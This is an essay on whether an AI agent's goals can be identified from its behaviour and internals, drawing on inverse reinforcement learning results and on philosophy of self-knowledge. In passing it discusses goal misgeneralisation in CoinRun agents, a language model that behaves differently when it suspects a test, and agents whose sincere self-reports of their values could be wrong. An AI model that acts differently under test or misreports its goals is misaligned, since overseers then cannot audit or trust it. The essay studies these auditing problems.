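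An agent may also store less than its Q-values. To choose well, it only needs to know how far each action falls short of the best one. These differences are called *advantages*. In the example they are 0 for x and −1 for y in state A, and 0 and −4 in state B. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that a further change to the reward function, called potential shaping, leaves the advantages the same. It gives each state s a number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s'. If Φ(A) is 2 and Φ(B) is 0, the reward for x in A in World 1 falls from 1 to 0, and the reward for y falls from −1 to −3. The agent still prefers x by the same margin, but x no longer earns a reward, and the agent stays in A to avoid the penalty for leaving. An auditor who knew the advantages and the world exactly could not tell which of the two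 reward functions the agent had.

### An agent with its own model of the world

The agent in the example has only a table, but more sophisticated agents plan ahead using a model of the world, which includes an estimate of T. An auditor could find this estimate and use it to calculate R without looking outside the agent. An agent that expected x to lead to B would also differ internally from one that expected x to keep it in A, so the two would not be a case of step 3. If the agent's model was wrong, the calculation would still show what the agent was trying to achieve given what it believed, which is arguably what the auditor wants to know.

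This is a strong reply, but it works only if the agent has such a model and bases its choices on it. An agent that has learned good habits by trial and error may not. The auditor also has to find the model and decode it. The probes of the Othello network recovered the board, which is the current state of a small world. T contains much more information, because it specifies what every action would do in every state.

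The model must also be connected to the right things outside the agent. Examining the model can show that the agent expects x to lead to B and wants to be in B, but not what B is. B could be a lake of water in one world and a lake of XYZ in another, as in the Twin Earth case, even though the agent's internal states are the same in both. So the reply can establish whether x is a means or an end for the agent, but not, by itself, what the end is.

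### Watching the agent in several worlds

Another way to narrow down the possible goals is to see what the agent does when its surroundings change. This is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) describes an agent on a grid that always takes the shortest path to a particular square. The agent may care only about that square, or it may also get a smaller reward from a second square that it sometimes passes on the way. An experimenter can find out which is true by putting up walls. In one layout, the agent goes to the second square when that takes at most 4 steps and reaching the first would take at least 11, which shows roughly how the two rewards compare.

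An experimenter who controlled where every action leads could measure all of an agent's rewards. The experimenter would first find the states the agent likes most and least by offering it choices between pairs of states. In every other state, the agent could then either stay or take a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise. The value of α at which the agent switches between staying and gambling shows where that state's reward lies between the two extremes. Amin and Singh prove that this takes few experiments, since each one can test many states at once. Only the unit and the zero point of the rewards remain undetermined, and these don't affect behaviour.

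They also ran simulations on ten-by-ten grids in which one square was worth 10 and five others were worth 1. The best method that used only one environment misjudged the value of at least one square by more than 5 on average.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study agents that choose partly at random but favour better actions. If π(a|s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, and λ measures how random its choices are, then the reward functions that fit its behaviour are

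R(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) − γ Σ T(s'|s,a) v(s') + v(s)

where v(s), the long-run value of being in state s, can be any number at all. Even perfect knowledge of the agent's behaviour in one environment therefore leaves one unknown number for each state. Observing the agent in a second environment removes this freedom, except for a constant added to every reward, as long as the two environments are different enough. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the exact condition that a pair of environments must meet.

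These results depend on strong assumptions. The agent must act optimally, or with a known kind of randomness, in every environment, and its reward function must stay the same throughout. The observer must know T for each environment. The reward must also not depend on where an action leads. Otherwise, potential shaping remains possible however many environments the observer tries, though this is fairly harmless because potential shaping never changes which behaviour is optimal.

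The assumption of optimal behaviour is a bigger problem. Suppose we train the table agent in World 2, where it learns to choose x to get to B, and then move it to World 1 without further training. It will keep choosing x and never reach B. An observer who assumed it was acting optimally would conclude that it liked something about x or A, and would rule out the reward function it was actually trained on. Changing the environment is only informative if the agent notices the change and makes new plans, which requires a model of the world. Without one, it could adapt only by learning from new rewards, which the experimenter would have to supply. A language model that suspects a test creates a similar difficulty, because it is responding to a different environment from the one the auditor had in mind.

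### Wants and mistakes

Someone who loses every game of chess may be a bad player trying to win, or a good one losing on purpose. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) formalizes this problem by describing an agent as a pair (p, R), where R is its reward function and p is its *planner*, a rule for turning a reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all the agent's skills and biases. An observer sees only the agent's policy π, which is what it would do in each state, and a pair fits the observations if p(R) = π.

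For any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two. Without assumptions about the planner, therefore, even complete knowledge of someone's behaviour rules out no reward function. Three pairs always fit:

- The agent wants nothing in particular, and its planner produces π whatever the reward function is.
- The agent gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what π prescribes and 0 for anything else, and its planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
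- The agent has the negative of that reward function, and its planner always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

None of these is a plausible account of a person's values. The usual way to exclude far-fetched explanations is to prefer the simplest one, and Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Applying p to R produces π for any pair that fits, so no such pair can be much simpler than π. A program that produces π needs only a few more instructions to produce any of the three pairs above, so all three are close to as simple as possible.

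A sensible account of human values would probably be more complicated, because it would have to specify which choices are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. In one experiment, having people think about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to include the size of this effect for each kind of purchase.

This part of the argument is weaker, and Armstrong and Mindermann present its conclusion as a conjecture. An account that contains a lot of information about biases doesn't necessarily take a longer program than the behaviour alone. The shortest program that reproduces human behaviour might work by representing people's wants and biases, and then the sensible pair would be about as simple as the others.

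The argument about opposite goals does not rely on the conjecture. If a planner and reward function fit the behaviour, reversing the sign of every reward and having the planner reverse the signs back first gives a new pair that produces the same behaviour. The new pair takes only a few more instructions to write down. A strict preference for the shortest program might still favour the original, but the margin is so small that it could depend on the programming language, which makes it a weak basis for deciding whether someone wants a thing or its opposite.

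Watching the agent in more environments may not help, because a planner can include a response to each of them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people who agree about what others want must share assumptions about what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these *normative assumptions*.

An auditor who can look inside the agent has more evidence. If a network compares several plans and chooses the one with the highest score, its behaviour is not simply fixed regardless of its goals. But the auditor still has to decide that a high score means the network favours the plan. Someone could instead claim that the score measures how much the network dislikes a plan, and that the network reliably picks the plan it dislikes most. We would reject this because we assume that agents generally try to get what they want. Gilg and colleagues rely on the same assumption in their preference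 probe, which treats the tasks a model chooses more often as the ones it favours. The assumption is reasonable, but it does not come from examining a network.

### Consistent readings of one machine

Armstrong and Mindermann's pairs only have to fit an agent's behaviour. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, set a stricter test that involves its internal states. They define an *interpretation map*, which assigns each internal state of a machine a belief, meaning a set of probabilities for something the machine can't observe directly. The map has to be consistent, so when an input moves the machine from one state to another, the new state's belief must be the result of applying Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence, to the old belief and the input.

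This rules out many interpretations. For example, if a machine has finitely many states and any input might take it from any state to any other, the only consistent maps assign the same belief to every state. But some machines have several consistent interpretations. One example in the paper is a machine that counts two kinds of input, which we can call heads and tails. On one interpretation, it is estimating the bias of a coin that could have any bias. On another, it is inferring whether the coin lands heads 75 percent or 25 percent of the time.

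These interpretations can give very different predictions, even though both fit every step of the machine's counting. Suppose the machine has counted 103 heads and 101 tails, and that it began by treating all the possibilities as equally likely. On the first interpretation, its estimate of the chance of heads on the next toss is about 50 percent. On the second, only the difference between the counts matters. Each extra head triples the odds in favour of the coin that usually lands heads, so a lead of two makes the odds 9 to 1, and the machine's estimate is 70 percent.

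In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) extended the method to goals. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent can't see the full state of the world. To interpret a machine as solving one, we must assign it a reward function as well as beliefs, and its outputs must be the best actions given both. The rewards are part of the interpretation, so the machine never has to observe them.

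The same mechanism can fit opposite goals if the beliefs attributed to it also change. Suppose the counting machine watches a light that flashes green or red after each toss, then guesses how the next toss will land. It says "heads" whenever it has counted more green flashes than red. It might believe that green means heads and want to guess correctly, or believe that green means tails and want to guess wrongly. On either interpretation, its beliefs update consistently and its guesses are optimal.

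Checking how the light is wired can settle this only if we also assume that the machine's beliefs are mostly right. If green does mean heads, the first interpretation gives the machine a true belief and the second gives it a false one, but consistency does not require true beliefs. Biehl and Virgo's definition depends only on the machine, so an agent can reason perfectly about a world that is nothing like its own. Virgo and colleagues leave open whether wider facts, such as what a machine's designer intended or what evolution selected for, could decide such cases. Externalists use outside facts like these to settle content.

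*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) combines beliefs and goals in a single object called a *teleo-environment*. This is an imagined world with a signal that marks success, though the agent may never observe the signal. An agent fits a teleo-environment if its behaviour gives it the best possible chance of succeeding there at least once.

One of their examples shows why it is hard to separate an agent's beliefs from its goals. The agent's first step has a 90 percent chance of success. It enters one room if it succeeds and another if it fails, but it can't tell the rooms apart. To succeed at the next step, it must press a different button in each room. Since it only needs to succeed once, it should always press the button for the room it enters after a failure, even though it is probably in the other one. An observer could say that the agent wrongly believes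 it has failed, or that it thinks it has probably succeeded and doesn't care about succeeding again.

McGregor and colleagues also prove that every deterministic system, one that always responds the same way to the same history of inputs, is the unique best solution to some teleo-environment. Their proof uses an imagined world in which the system loses all chance of success as soon as it departs from its actual behaviour. They doubt that such an interpretation would ever be useful, and they acknowledge that their framework can't yet determine which interpretations are better than others. They suspect that the answer involves limits on what an agent can compute. The theorem shows that fitting some goal is no evidence that a system has that goal, but it doesn't show that all goals explain the system's behaviour equally well.

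### The objection from Quine and Davidson

Philosophers found a similar problem in translation. In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit", but it could also mean "undetached part of a rabbit", since one is present whenever the other is. Asking the speaker further questions won't settle the matter, because the linguist can keep either translation by changing how other words are translated. Donald Davidson extended the problem to the speaker's beliefs, because working out what people mean requires some idea of what they believe, and vice versa.

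*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a talk for the 2026 meeting of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, directs this argument at Chalmers, who hopes researchers will eventually achieve *thought logging*, which would turn a system's internal processes into a running record of its beliefs, goals and other attitudes. The talk argues that if attitudes are whatever best makes sense of an agent's behaviour and internal organisation, several incompatible records may make sense of them equally well. The log would then depend partly on the interpreter's choices. The talk concludes that we should either give up this view of attitudes or find constraints strict enough to leave only one interpretation.

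The counting machine is a small, exact example of what Quine and Davidson had in mind, but it doesn't show that a system as complex as a language model would have equally good rival interpretations. An interpretation of a more complex system has to fit many more internal connections. However, the sign reversal in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument works for an agent of any complexity.

Some of this indeterminacy is harmless. Davidson compared it to the choice between Fahrenheit and Celsius, where different numbers record the same facts. The choice of unit and zero point for a reward function is harmless in the same way. Quine's rabbits are nearly as harmless for an auditor, because an AI system that protected undetached rabbit parts would have to protect rabbits. The choice between the two interpretations of the guessing machine matters, because someone who wanted to help it would have to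 know whether to help it guess correctly or wrongly. Davidson's remedy was the *principle of charity*, by which interpreters should prefer interpretations that make an agent mostly right and mostly rational. This would favour the ordinary interpretation of the guessing machine, but only for an interpreter who knew how the light was wired.

### The coin and the fly

The same problem has come up in trained networks. In the video game CoinRun, a character runs and jumps through a level from left to right. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues reported training agents on levels where a coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall, and rewarding them for reaching it. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the end of the level. Until then, "get the coin" and "get to the right-hand wall" had fitted their behaviour equally well. Both goals also fitted the training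 history, since every rewarded run ended at the wall.

Moving the coin was a good test because the two goals then required different actions. One could still say that an agent wanted the coin but believed it was at the far right, whatever the agent saw. An auditor could look for evidence of this by finding the network activity that registers a coin and changing it. If this did not change where the agent ran, the coin would not help explain the agent's choices at that moment, although it would still help explain how the agent acquired the habit.

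No such experiment can settle what a frog is after when it snaps. Like a toad, it snaps at small, dark, moving things, so it will snap at a pellet flicked past it as well as at a fly. Biologists could trace every nerve involved and predict every snap, and philosophers would still disagree about whether the frog was after flies or dark specks. Snapping at a pellet is a mistake if the frog is after flies, but a success if it is after dark specks, as Neander's view of toads suggests. We only need to know how the frog reacts and what is in the pond to predict what it will swallow, but to give it what it wants, we would have to decide whether a pellet is one of the things it wants.

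## Whether having a value means being able to know it

We can't ask a frog what it is after, but people can say what they want, and we usually believe them. The first-person half of self-transparency is the claim that every agent with a value knows it has that value. If this were true, an honest agent able to talk could tell us which interpretation of its behaviour was correct. Philosophers have argued about the claim since Descartes, mostly with people in mind.

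### Four claims about knowing what you value

Someone who says that people know their own values may mean any of four things:

- *Self-intimation*: whoever has a value knows that they have it.
- *Infallibility*: people's beliefs about their own values are never wrong.
- *Peculiar access*: each person has a way of finding out their own values that nobody else can use.
- *Transparency*: people find out what they value by attending to the world, and not by looking inward.

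The philosopher Alex Byrne, in *Knowing What I Want*, calls self-intimation extremely implausible, using a belief as his example. At the office, Pam can't remember her new officemate's name, but on the train home she recalls that it is Andy. She must have believed this all along to recall it, but at the office she was in no position to know that she believed it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* describes a similar case involving a desire. Kate wants to live in the city, but she relies on another person's opinion of what she wants and forms a false belief about it. Her case counts against infallibility because her belief is false, and against self-intimation because she doesn't know what she wants. A defender of infallibility could say that people are infallible only when they use their own special method, which Kate did not, but this defence only works if such a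 method exists.

Peculiar access is much easier to believe. Jim, sitting quietly, can know that he wants a cup of tea without watching what he does. To find out whether Pam wants coffee, he has to ask or observe her. Byrne distinguishes this from *privileged access*, which means only that people's beliefs about their own minds are more likely to amount to knowledge than their beliefs about other minds. People can have one without the other. For example, they have their own way of telling whether they are anxious, but they may be no better at it than their friends.

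Byrne thinks that people have both kinds of access to their desires, though he admits that this access is less secure for some desires than for others. We would hardly question whether Jim wants tea, but we might reasonably question whether he really wants to run the company or stay single forever. Most of what people call their values is more like these ambitions than like a desire for tea.

### Finding out what you want by looking at the world

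The transparency claim, which is different from self-transparency despite its name, comes from the philosopher Gareth Evans, who wrote in 1982 that when people say what they believe, their eyes are "directed outward — upon the world". If someone asks whether you think there will be a third world war, you think about armies and treaties, not about yourself. The Blog of the APA's *Seeing Through Ourselves* (2025) points out that it isn't obvious why facts about Eastern Europe, for example, should tell you anything about your own beliefs, and that Evans did little to explain why.

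Byrne explains it with a rule: if p, believe that you believe that p. If you follow this rule, you will always be right about what you believe, because you can only follow it if you take p to be true, and that is already believing p. It would be a terrible rule for finding out what Pam believes, because she doesn't know most facts. The rule works for your own beliefs even when p is false. Suppose Jim thinks it is raining because Pam came in with a wet umbrella, but the rain stopped an hour ago. If he follows the rule, he will still be right that he believes it is raining.

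The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker used a similar idea to defend a limited form of self-intimation. MIT's *Topics in Philosophy of Mind* (2005) describes his case of George, who is rational but supposedly "self-blind", with no first-person way of knowing his beliefs. George would notice how odd it is to say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", so he would learn to answer "Do you believe it is raining?" exactly as he answers "Is it raining?" He would then speak and act like anyone else. Shoemaker concluded that a rational agent cannot be self-blind. One could also conclude that correct answers are weak evidence of self-knowledge, because George can give them without examining his own mind.

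Desires are harder to fit into this account. Byrne's critics object that no question about the world answers "Do I want this?" in the way that "Is it so?" answers "Do I believe it?". Byrne thinks there must be one, because if people knew their beliefs through one capacity and their desires and sensations through another, we would expect some people to have lost only one capacity. Such a person might report beliefs normally but have to infer an itch from noticing that they are scratching, and this never seems to happen.

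In *Transparency and Self-Knowledge* (2018), Byrne proposed a rule for desire: if doing something is a desirable option, believe that you want to do it. Unlike the rule for belief, this one can fail. Someone slumped on a sofa may see that a bicycle ride would be the better option and still not want to go.

In *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), Richard Moran claims that people can know their own attitudes without evidence or self-observation (quoted in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Moran, Authority and Estrangement*, 2003). He says they do this by making up their minds. If someone asks whether you want to change jobs, you consider the reasons for changing, and your answer settles what you want. This account fits desires that follow from judgements, but not cravings. A smoker who decides that smoking isn't worth it would be wrong to conclude that the desire to smoke has gone.

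Gertler (2011), in *Self-knowledge and the transparency of belief*, raises a further difficulty for the whole method by arguing that considering whether p may create a new belief instead of revealing an old one. The same could happen with values. Someone who has never thought about whether animals matter can work out an answer when asked, and may live by it from then on. But that answer is poor evidence of what guided their earlier choices, which is usually what we want to know when we ask about an agent's values.

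### Boghossian's traveller

All these methods assume that people who want water can tell that they want water. *Content and Self-Knowledge* (Boghossian, 1989) argues that externalism makes this hard to explain. It considers three ways people could know their own thoughts: by inference, by inner observation, or on the basis of nothing.

People can't know their own minds by inference alone. To infer that I want tea from my belief that I am walking towards the kettle, I must first know that I have that belief. If all knowledge of my own mind came from inference, I could never make the first inference. People also know what they have just thought before the thought has affected their behaviour.

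Boghossian argued that if externalism is true, so that a thought's content depends on its relations to other things, people cannot learn that content by looking inward. If a country's coins were all identical in metal, size and design, but were worth five or ten cents depending on which mint made them, nobody could tell a coin's value by looking at it. Looking inward at a thought would likewise not reveal the relations that determine its content.

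There is a quick answer to this. You can know that you are holding a dime without being able to detect every possible forgery, as long as there are no forgeries around. Boghossian agreed, and so he described someone who does live among forgeries. This person travels between Earth and Twin Earth, the planet where the liquid called "water" is XYZ, without ever realising it. The argument, known as the *slow-switching* argument, then goes as follows:

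1. After a long enough stay on either planet, the traveller's "water" thoughts are about the local liquid.
2. The traveller notices no difference when they change.
3. To know something, people must be able to rule out the alternatives that are real possibilities in their situation.
4. For this traveller, a thought about the other planet's liquid is a real possibility.
5. Introspection can't rule it out, because both thoughts seem the same.
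6. So the traveller does not know by introspection what the thought is about.

If externalism applies to desires, neither can the traveller know by introspection which liquid he wants.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism and Self-Knowledge* (2013) reports Ted Warfield's reply that the argument shows only that self-knowledge is not guaranteed, since most of us are not travelling between planets. Peter Ludlow answered that smaller switches happen all the time. The meanings of "chicory" and "endive" are swapped between British and American English, so an American who moved to London could come to want a different salad leaf while using the same word. Warfield's point still holds logically, but how often switches happen depends on the kind of agent. A company could move the stock model described earlier from the mill to the brewery overnight. If the model's users determine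 what it means by "corn", it would be in the traveller's position after every such move.

Boghossian did not think that narrow content would help. On the usual account of narrow content, a thought is about water and not gin because of its causal role, meaning what tends to cause it and what it tends to cause. Nobody can observe a causal role at a glance. But people obviously can tell whether they are thinking about water or gin, so this part of the argument seems to rule out knowledge that people have. Boghossian did not believe that we are ignorant of our own minds. He presented the argument as a paradox and said he couldn't see which of the three options was right.

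### McKinsey's argument

Michael McKinsey (1991), in *Anti-Individualism and Privileged Access*, argued in the opposite direction. If externalism were true and people knew their own minds just by thinking, he said, they would know too much. His example is Oscar's thought that water is wet, but he means his principle to cover desires too. Applied to a desire, the argument says that these three claims can't all be true:

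1. Oscar can know that he wants water without investigating the world.
2. "Oscar wants water" implies E, a fact about his surroundings, such as that water exists.
3. Nobody can know E without investigating the world.

If Oscar could know by reflection alone that he wants water, and wanting water implies E, then he could also deduce E by reflection alone.

The meaning of "implies" matters here. Tyler Burge, who devised the arthritis case, had pointed out in 1988 that something we know directly can depend on something we don't. Oscar could not have existed without his mother, but he can know that he exists without knowing anything about her. He can't deduce her existence by reflection alone, because the connection between his existence and hers is not conceptual. McKinsey replied that if this kind of dependence were enough, every mental state would count as wide, since Oscar couldn't have any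 mental state without having had a mother. For externalism to be an interesting claim, he argued, the idea of wanting water has to imply something about the outside world, and then Oscar can deduce that fact by reflection alone.

One response is to deny that wanting water implies E. Twin Earth shows that contact with water is enough for thoughts about water, not that it is necessary. Burge suggested that someone on a dry planet could arrive at the concept by theorising about H₂O molecules. Martin Davies and Crispin Wright instead accept the deduction but deny that Oscar could learn anything from it. If he doubted whether there was any water, he would have equal reason to doubt whether his desire was for water, so he must already take E for granted.

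The second reply protects externalism but makes Oscar's mind less transparent to him, because his confidence about what he wants rests on an unchecked assumption about his surroundings. This need not make him a bad judge of his own desires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Byrne observed that McKinsey's argument threatens peculiar access but not privileged access. Oscar might still know his own mind better than anyone else does, even if he had no special way of knowing it.

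### Burge's reply

In *Individualism and Self-Knowledge* (1988), Burge answers the slow-switching problem by starting with judgements such as "I am thinking, with this very thought, that water is wet". You can't make this judgement without thinking that water is wet, so making it is enough to make it true. The judgement contains the thought it describes and inherits its content. If the environment makes the thought about H₂O, the judgement is about H₂O too. After a long stay on Twin Earth, both are about XYZ. The traveller is therefore right about what he is thinking on both planets, and he doesn't need to know which one he is on.

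The same mechanism helps with desires. When Oscar says "I want water", "water" stands for whatever liquid his desire is for, so he can't name the wrong liquid. If he does want some, his report is true in either world.

Inheriting content does not guarantee that the desire exists. As Boghossian pointed out, people can't judge that they are thinking of something without thinking of it, but they can judge that they want something without wanting it. They can make the same mistake about fears and long-standing beliefs. Even for thoughts, the guarantee lasts only as long as the thought does, since "I was just thinking that water is wet" could be false. The University of Notre Dame's *Burge on 'basic self-knowledge'* (2004) concludes that Burge's guarantee covers only present-tense judgements about current thoughts and judgements. Burge's reply therefore rules out Oscar being wrong about which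 liquid he wants, but not about whether he wants it, which is the more common mistake people make about their desires.

### A true report and a useful one

Burge's self-reports can be true without being enough to show what they refer to, like a lost walker's "I am here" on the phone to a rescue team. Suppose an auditor asks both copies of the stock model what they are trying to keep in stock, and both print "corn". If the local users determine what the word means, both reports are true, but "corn" means wheat at the mill and maize at the brewery. The auditor can't work out which grain is meant from the reports alone, but could by also knowing where each copy is.

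Burge accepted part of this. He said that if the traveller learned about the switches, he might not know whether yesterday's thought was about water or XYZ. Boghossian thought this concession defeated Burge's position. He argued that if the traveller knew yesterday what he was thinking, and has forgotten nothing, he should know it today. He doesn't, so he can't have known it yesterday.

Externalists have given several answers to this *memory argument*. The philosopher Anthony Brueckner replied that people can lose knowledge without forgetting anything. For example, a driver who knows there is a barn nearby may stop knowing it when he enters a county full of fake barn fronts. Ludlow suggested that memories change their content to fit the new environment. This would be useful to a traveller who learned on Earth that people can drown in "water", because he needs to remember that about the local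 liquid. Burge later argued that memory preserves the original content, so the traveller still knows what he thought yesterday, even if he can't tell that thought apart from the alternative.

Any of these answers may successfully defend the claim that the traveller knew his own thoughts, but none gives him a way to notice the change. If someone asked whether he had ever wanted a different liquid under the same name, he would say no, and according to externalism he would be wrong. An agent whose desires changed in this way would sincerely report that they had stayed the same.

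Many of Burge's defenders accept the distinction between reporting a thought correctly and telling it apart from others. Kevin Falvey and Joseph Owens (1994) called the second ability *comparative* knowledge of content. They agreed that externalists should not claim to have it, but held that people can know what they are thinking without it. *Deference and Self-Knowledge* notes that if switching takes self-knowledge away from people like the traveller, that already rules out the traditional Cartesian view that we necessarily know the contents of our own thoughts.

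Dorit Bar-On, in *Externalism and Self-Knowledge*, denies that ordinary self-knowledge has anything to do with telling contents apart. She compares it to knowing that you are sitting down. Even if you have an identical twin, you don't need to rule out that your twin is the one sitting, because you didn't identify yourself by your appearance. Similarly, a person who says "I want water" hasn't recognised the desire by an inner mark that a different desire could share. This explains well why Oscar has no need to doubt himself, but it doesn't help other people, because someone who hears a voice behind a door say "I am sitting down" still doesn't know which twin is in the room.

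In another defence, Gary Ebbs argues that the doubt undermines itself. To wonder whether "water" refers to H₂O or XYZ, the traveller must use words whose meaning is equally in doubt. That may be a problem for the traveller, but other people can describe both possibilities in their own words and sensibly ask which is true of him.

T. Parent, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, has argued that whether people know *what* they are thinking depends on why we are asking. Burge's kind of judgement is a good answer if a sceptic challenges Oscar to name one thing he is certain of, but not if the purpose is to tell two contents apart. Checking an agent's values is often the second kind of task, so the distinction still holds despite these defences, whatever we decide to call knowledge.

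Burge also tried to show that self-verifying judgements are more than automatically true. He argued that people are entitled to trust them because nobody could evaluate their own reasons without knowing what those reasons were, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Status of Self-Verifying Judgments* explains. The encyclopedia's *A Problem with Critical Reasoning* describes the objection that this self-knowledge is "hollow" because it doesn't protect the traveller from simple errors of logic. Suppose he keeps his old concept of water alongside the new one, which *Variations on Slow Switching*, another supplement to the same entry, treats as possible. He remembers that "water" from a spring cured him as a child, sees "water" on a menu, and concludes that the café sells what cured him. Both premises are true, but they are about different liquids, and he has no way of spotting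 the mistake.

How much this matters depends on what the agent cares about. A thirsty traveller would be happy with either liquid, as Woodling's bottle case showed, but one who wants to be cured would not.

### A desire that fades

The remaining reasons for doubt apply even if externalism is false. One is Timothy Williamson's argument against luminosity in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000). A condition is *luminous* if, whenever you are in it, you are in a position to know that you are. Teaching notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2015) treat luminosity as the form of self-intimation that concerns knowledge, and give everyday counterexamples, such as an unnoticed ringing in the ears. Williamson's argument applies even to people paying full attention.

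His own example is of someone who feels cold at dawn and slowly warms up until noon, but a desire works just as well. A diner sits down hungry and an hour later no longer wants to eat. Throughout the hour, she keeps asking herself whether she wants to eat. The hour can be divided into 3.6 million moments, each a millisecond long.

1. At the first moment, the diner wants to eat.
2. Suppose that wanting to eat is luminous. Then whenever she wants to eat, she knows it.
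3. She can't detect a change over one millisecond, so she is almost exactly as confident at one moment as at the next. If her confidence at one moment amounts to knowledge, it can't be misplaced a millisecond later. So if she knows at one moment that she wants to eat, she still wants to eat at the next.
4. It follows that she wants to eat at the second moment, knows it, and therefore wants to eat at the third moment, and so on to the end of the hour.
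5. But at the end of the hour she doesn't want to eat.

Williamson concluded that wanting to eat is not luminous. There must be moments when she wants to eat and can't know it.

This argument looks like the ancient puzzle of the heap, in which removing one grain at a time never seems to turn a heap into something else. Some critics think both arguments rely on vague words. Williamson replied that the third step would still be plausible if we gave "wants to eat" a precise boundary, because the step relies on the diner's limited ability to notice differences.

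Selim Berker (2008) made a more serious objection. The third step assumes that the desire could end while the belief in it continued. If wanting something partly consists in believing that you want it, the two might end together, and the diner would never be wrong. This is plausible for pain, but less so for desires, given people like Kate. In any case, the argument shows that people can't *always* know what they want, but only because they can be ignorant close to the boundary. It gives no reason to doubt that the diner knows what she wants when she is halfway through her soup.

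### Stockings, faces and moral opinions

Psychologists have found mistakes beyond borderline cases. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a consumer survey in which 52 shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had made any difference.

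In another experiment, students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and then answered apparently unrelated questions, such as naming a detergent, where the expected answer was Tide. Memorising the word pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answers from 10 to 20 percent. Students said they chose Tide because it was the best-known brand, or because their mothers used it. Nisbett and Wilson also found that people's explanations of their own behaviour tended to match the guesses of outsiders who had only heard a description of the situation. They concluded that people often explain their behaviour with common-sense theories of why anyone would act that way. Psychologists call a sincere but made-up explanation of this kind a *confabulation*.

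These experiments concern what causes people's choices. A shopper who is wrong about why she picked the stockings on the right may still be right that she prefers them. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know more than observers do about their own evaluations and plans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that even if people are often ignorant of their own minds, it doesn't follow that they are ignorant most of the time. But knowing what someone prefers reassures us less when we are investigating values, because to know whether a person values comfort or status, we need to know which of them drives the person's choices.

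Research on *choice blindness* tests whether people know what they chose. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive one. In some trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the other photograph and asked the participant to explain the choice. Participants noticed the swap at the time in only 13 percent of 354 such trials. Counting every later sign of suspicion raised the figure to no more than 26 percent. Some participants explained their choice by pointing to features that only the wrong face had, such as earrings.

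Faces are a matter of taste, and people may not have cared much which one they had picked. In 2012, Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg ran a similar test with moral opinions. They gave 160 people a survey with statements about moral principles and current issues, then used a hidden strip of paper to reverse two of the statements before participants discussed their answers. Someone who had agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor email traffic, for example, now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted to. Of the participants, 69 percent accepted at least one reversed statement, and about half argued clearly for the opposite of what they had said.

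A defender of self-knowledge can say that these participants misremembered an answer and trusted a piece of paper in their own handwriting. Their reports may even have been accurate by the time they gave them, since Johansson and colleagues later found that people who had accepted a swapped face tended to prefer it when they chose again. This is a fair point in defense of infallibility about current preferences, but it makes the reports less useful. If a strip of paper can reverse a person's view, then either the view was hardly a settled value, or the person had a settled value and failed to consult it.

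### Interpreting ourselves

Peter Carruthers argued more generally in *The Opacity of Mind* (2011) that people work out their own beliefs and desires with the same faculty they use to understand other people, and that this faculty has to interpret sensory evidence in both cases. People seem to know themselves directly, he argued, because they don't notice that they are interpreting.

As *Introspection, transparency, and desire* notes, Carruthers allowed that the two cases differ, because people are aware of their own sensations and mental images without interpreting them. On his account, Jim has a dry mouth, pictures a steaming mug and hears himself say inwardly "Tea would be nice", and from this he concludes that he wants tea. He has none of this evidence about Pam. The account also explains confabulation, because when the evidence is misleading, the interpretation will be wrong but still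 seem like direct knowledge.

Boghossian argued against an older theory of this kind, Gilbert Ryle's view that people learn about their own minds by observing their behaviour. If you suddenly think that even lousy composers sometimes write great arias, you know at once that you thought it, before you have done anything that could serve as evidence. This example works well against Ryle but less well against Carruthers, who counts inner speech as evidence. A better objection to Carruthers is that inner speech needs interpreting too. The words "Tea would be nice" could express a desire, a memory of what someone else said or a line from a play, but people rarely wonder which. Carruthers can answer that they interpret the words quickly and unconsciously, as they do when they listen to a friend.

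Even if Carruthers is right, people may still be the best judges of their own desires, because they have more evidence about themselves than anyone else. They would have privileged access to their desires, but not direct access. Their reports would then need some outside support, which they usually have in ordinary life. Byrne says that Jim earns his authority about wanting tea by then drinking it and looking satisfied. Checking his wish to stay single for ever in the same way would take the rest of his life.

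## Whether language models can report their own goals

Researchers can check some of a language model's self-reports in minutes by putting a particular state into the network, asking the model about it, and comparing the answer with what they put there. They have done this with single concepts, preferences and whole patterns of behaviour.

### What would count as introspection

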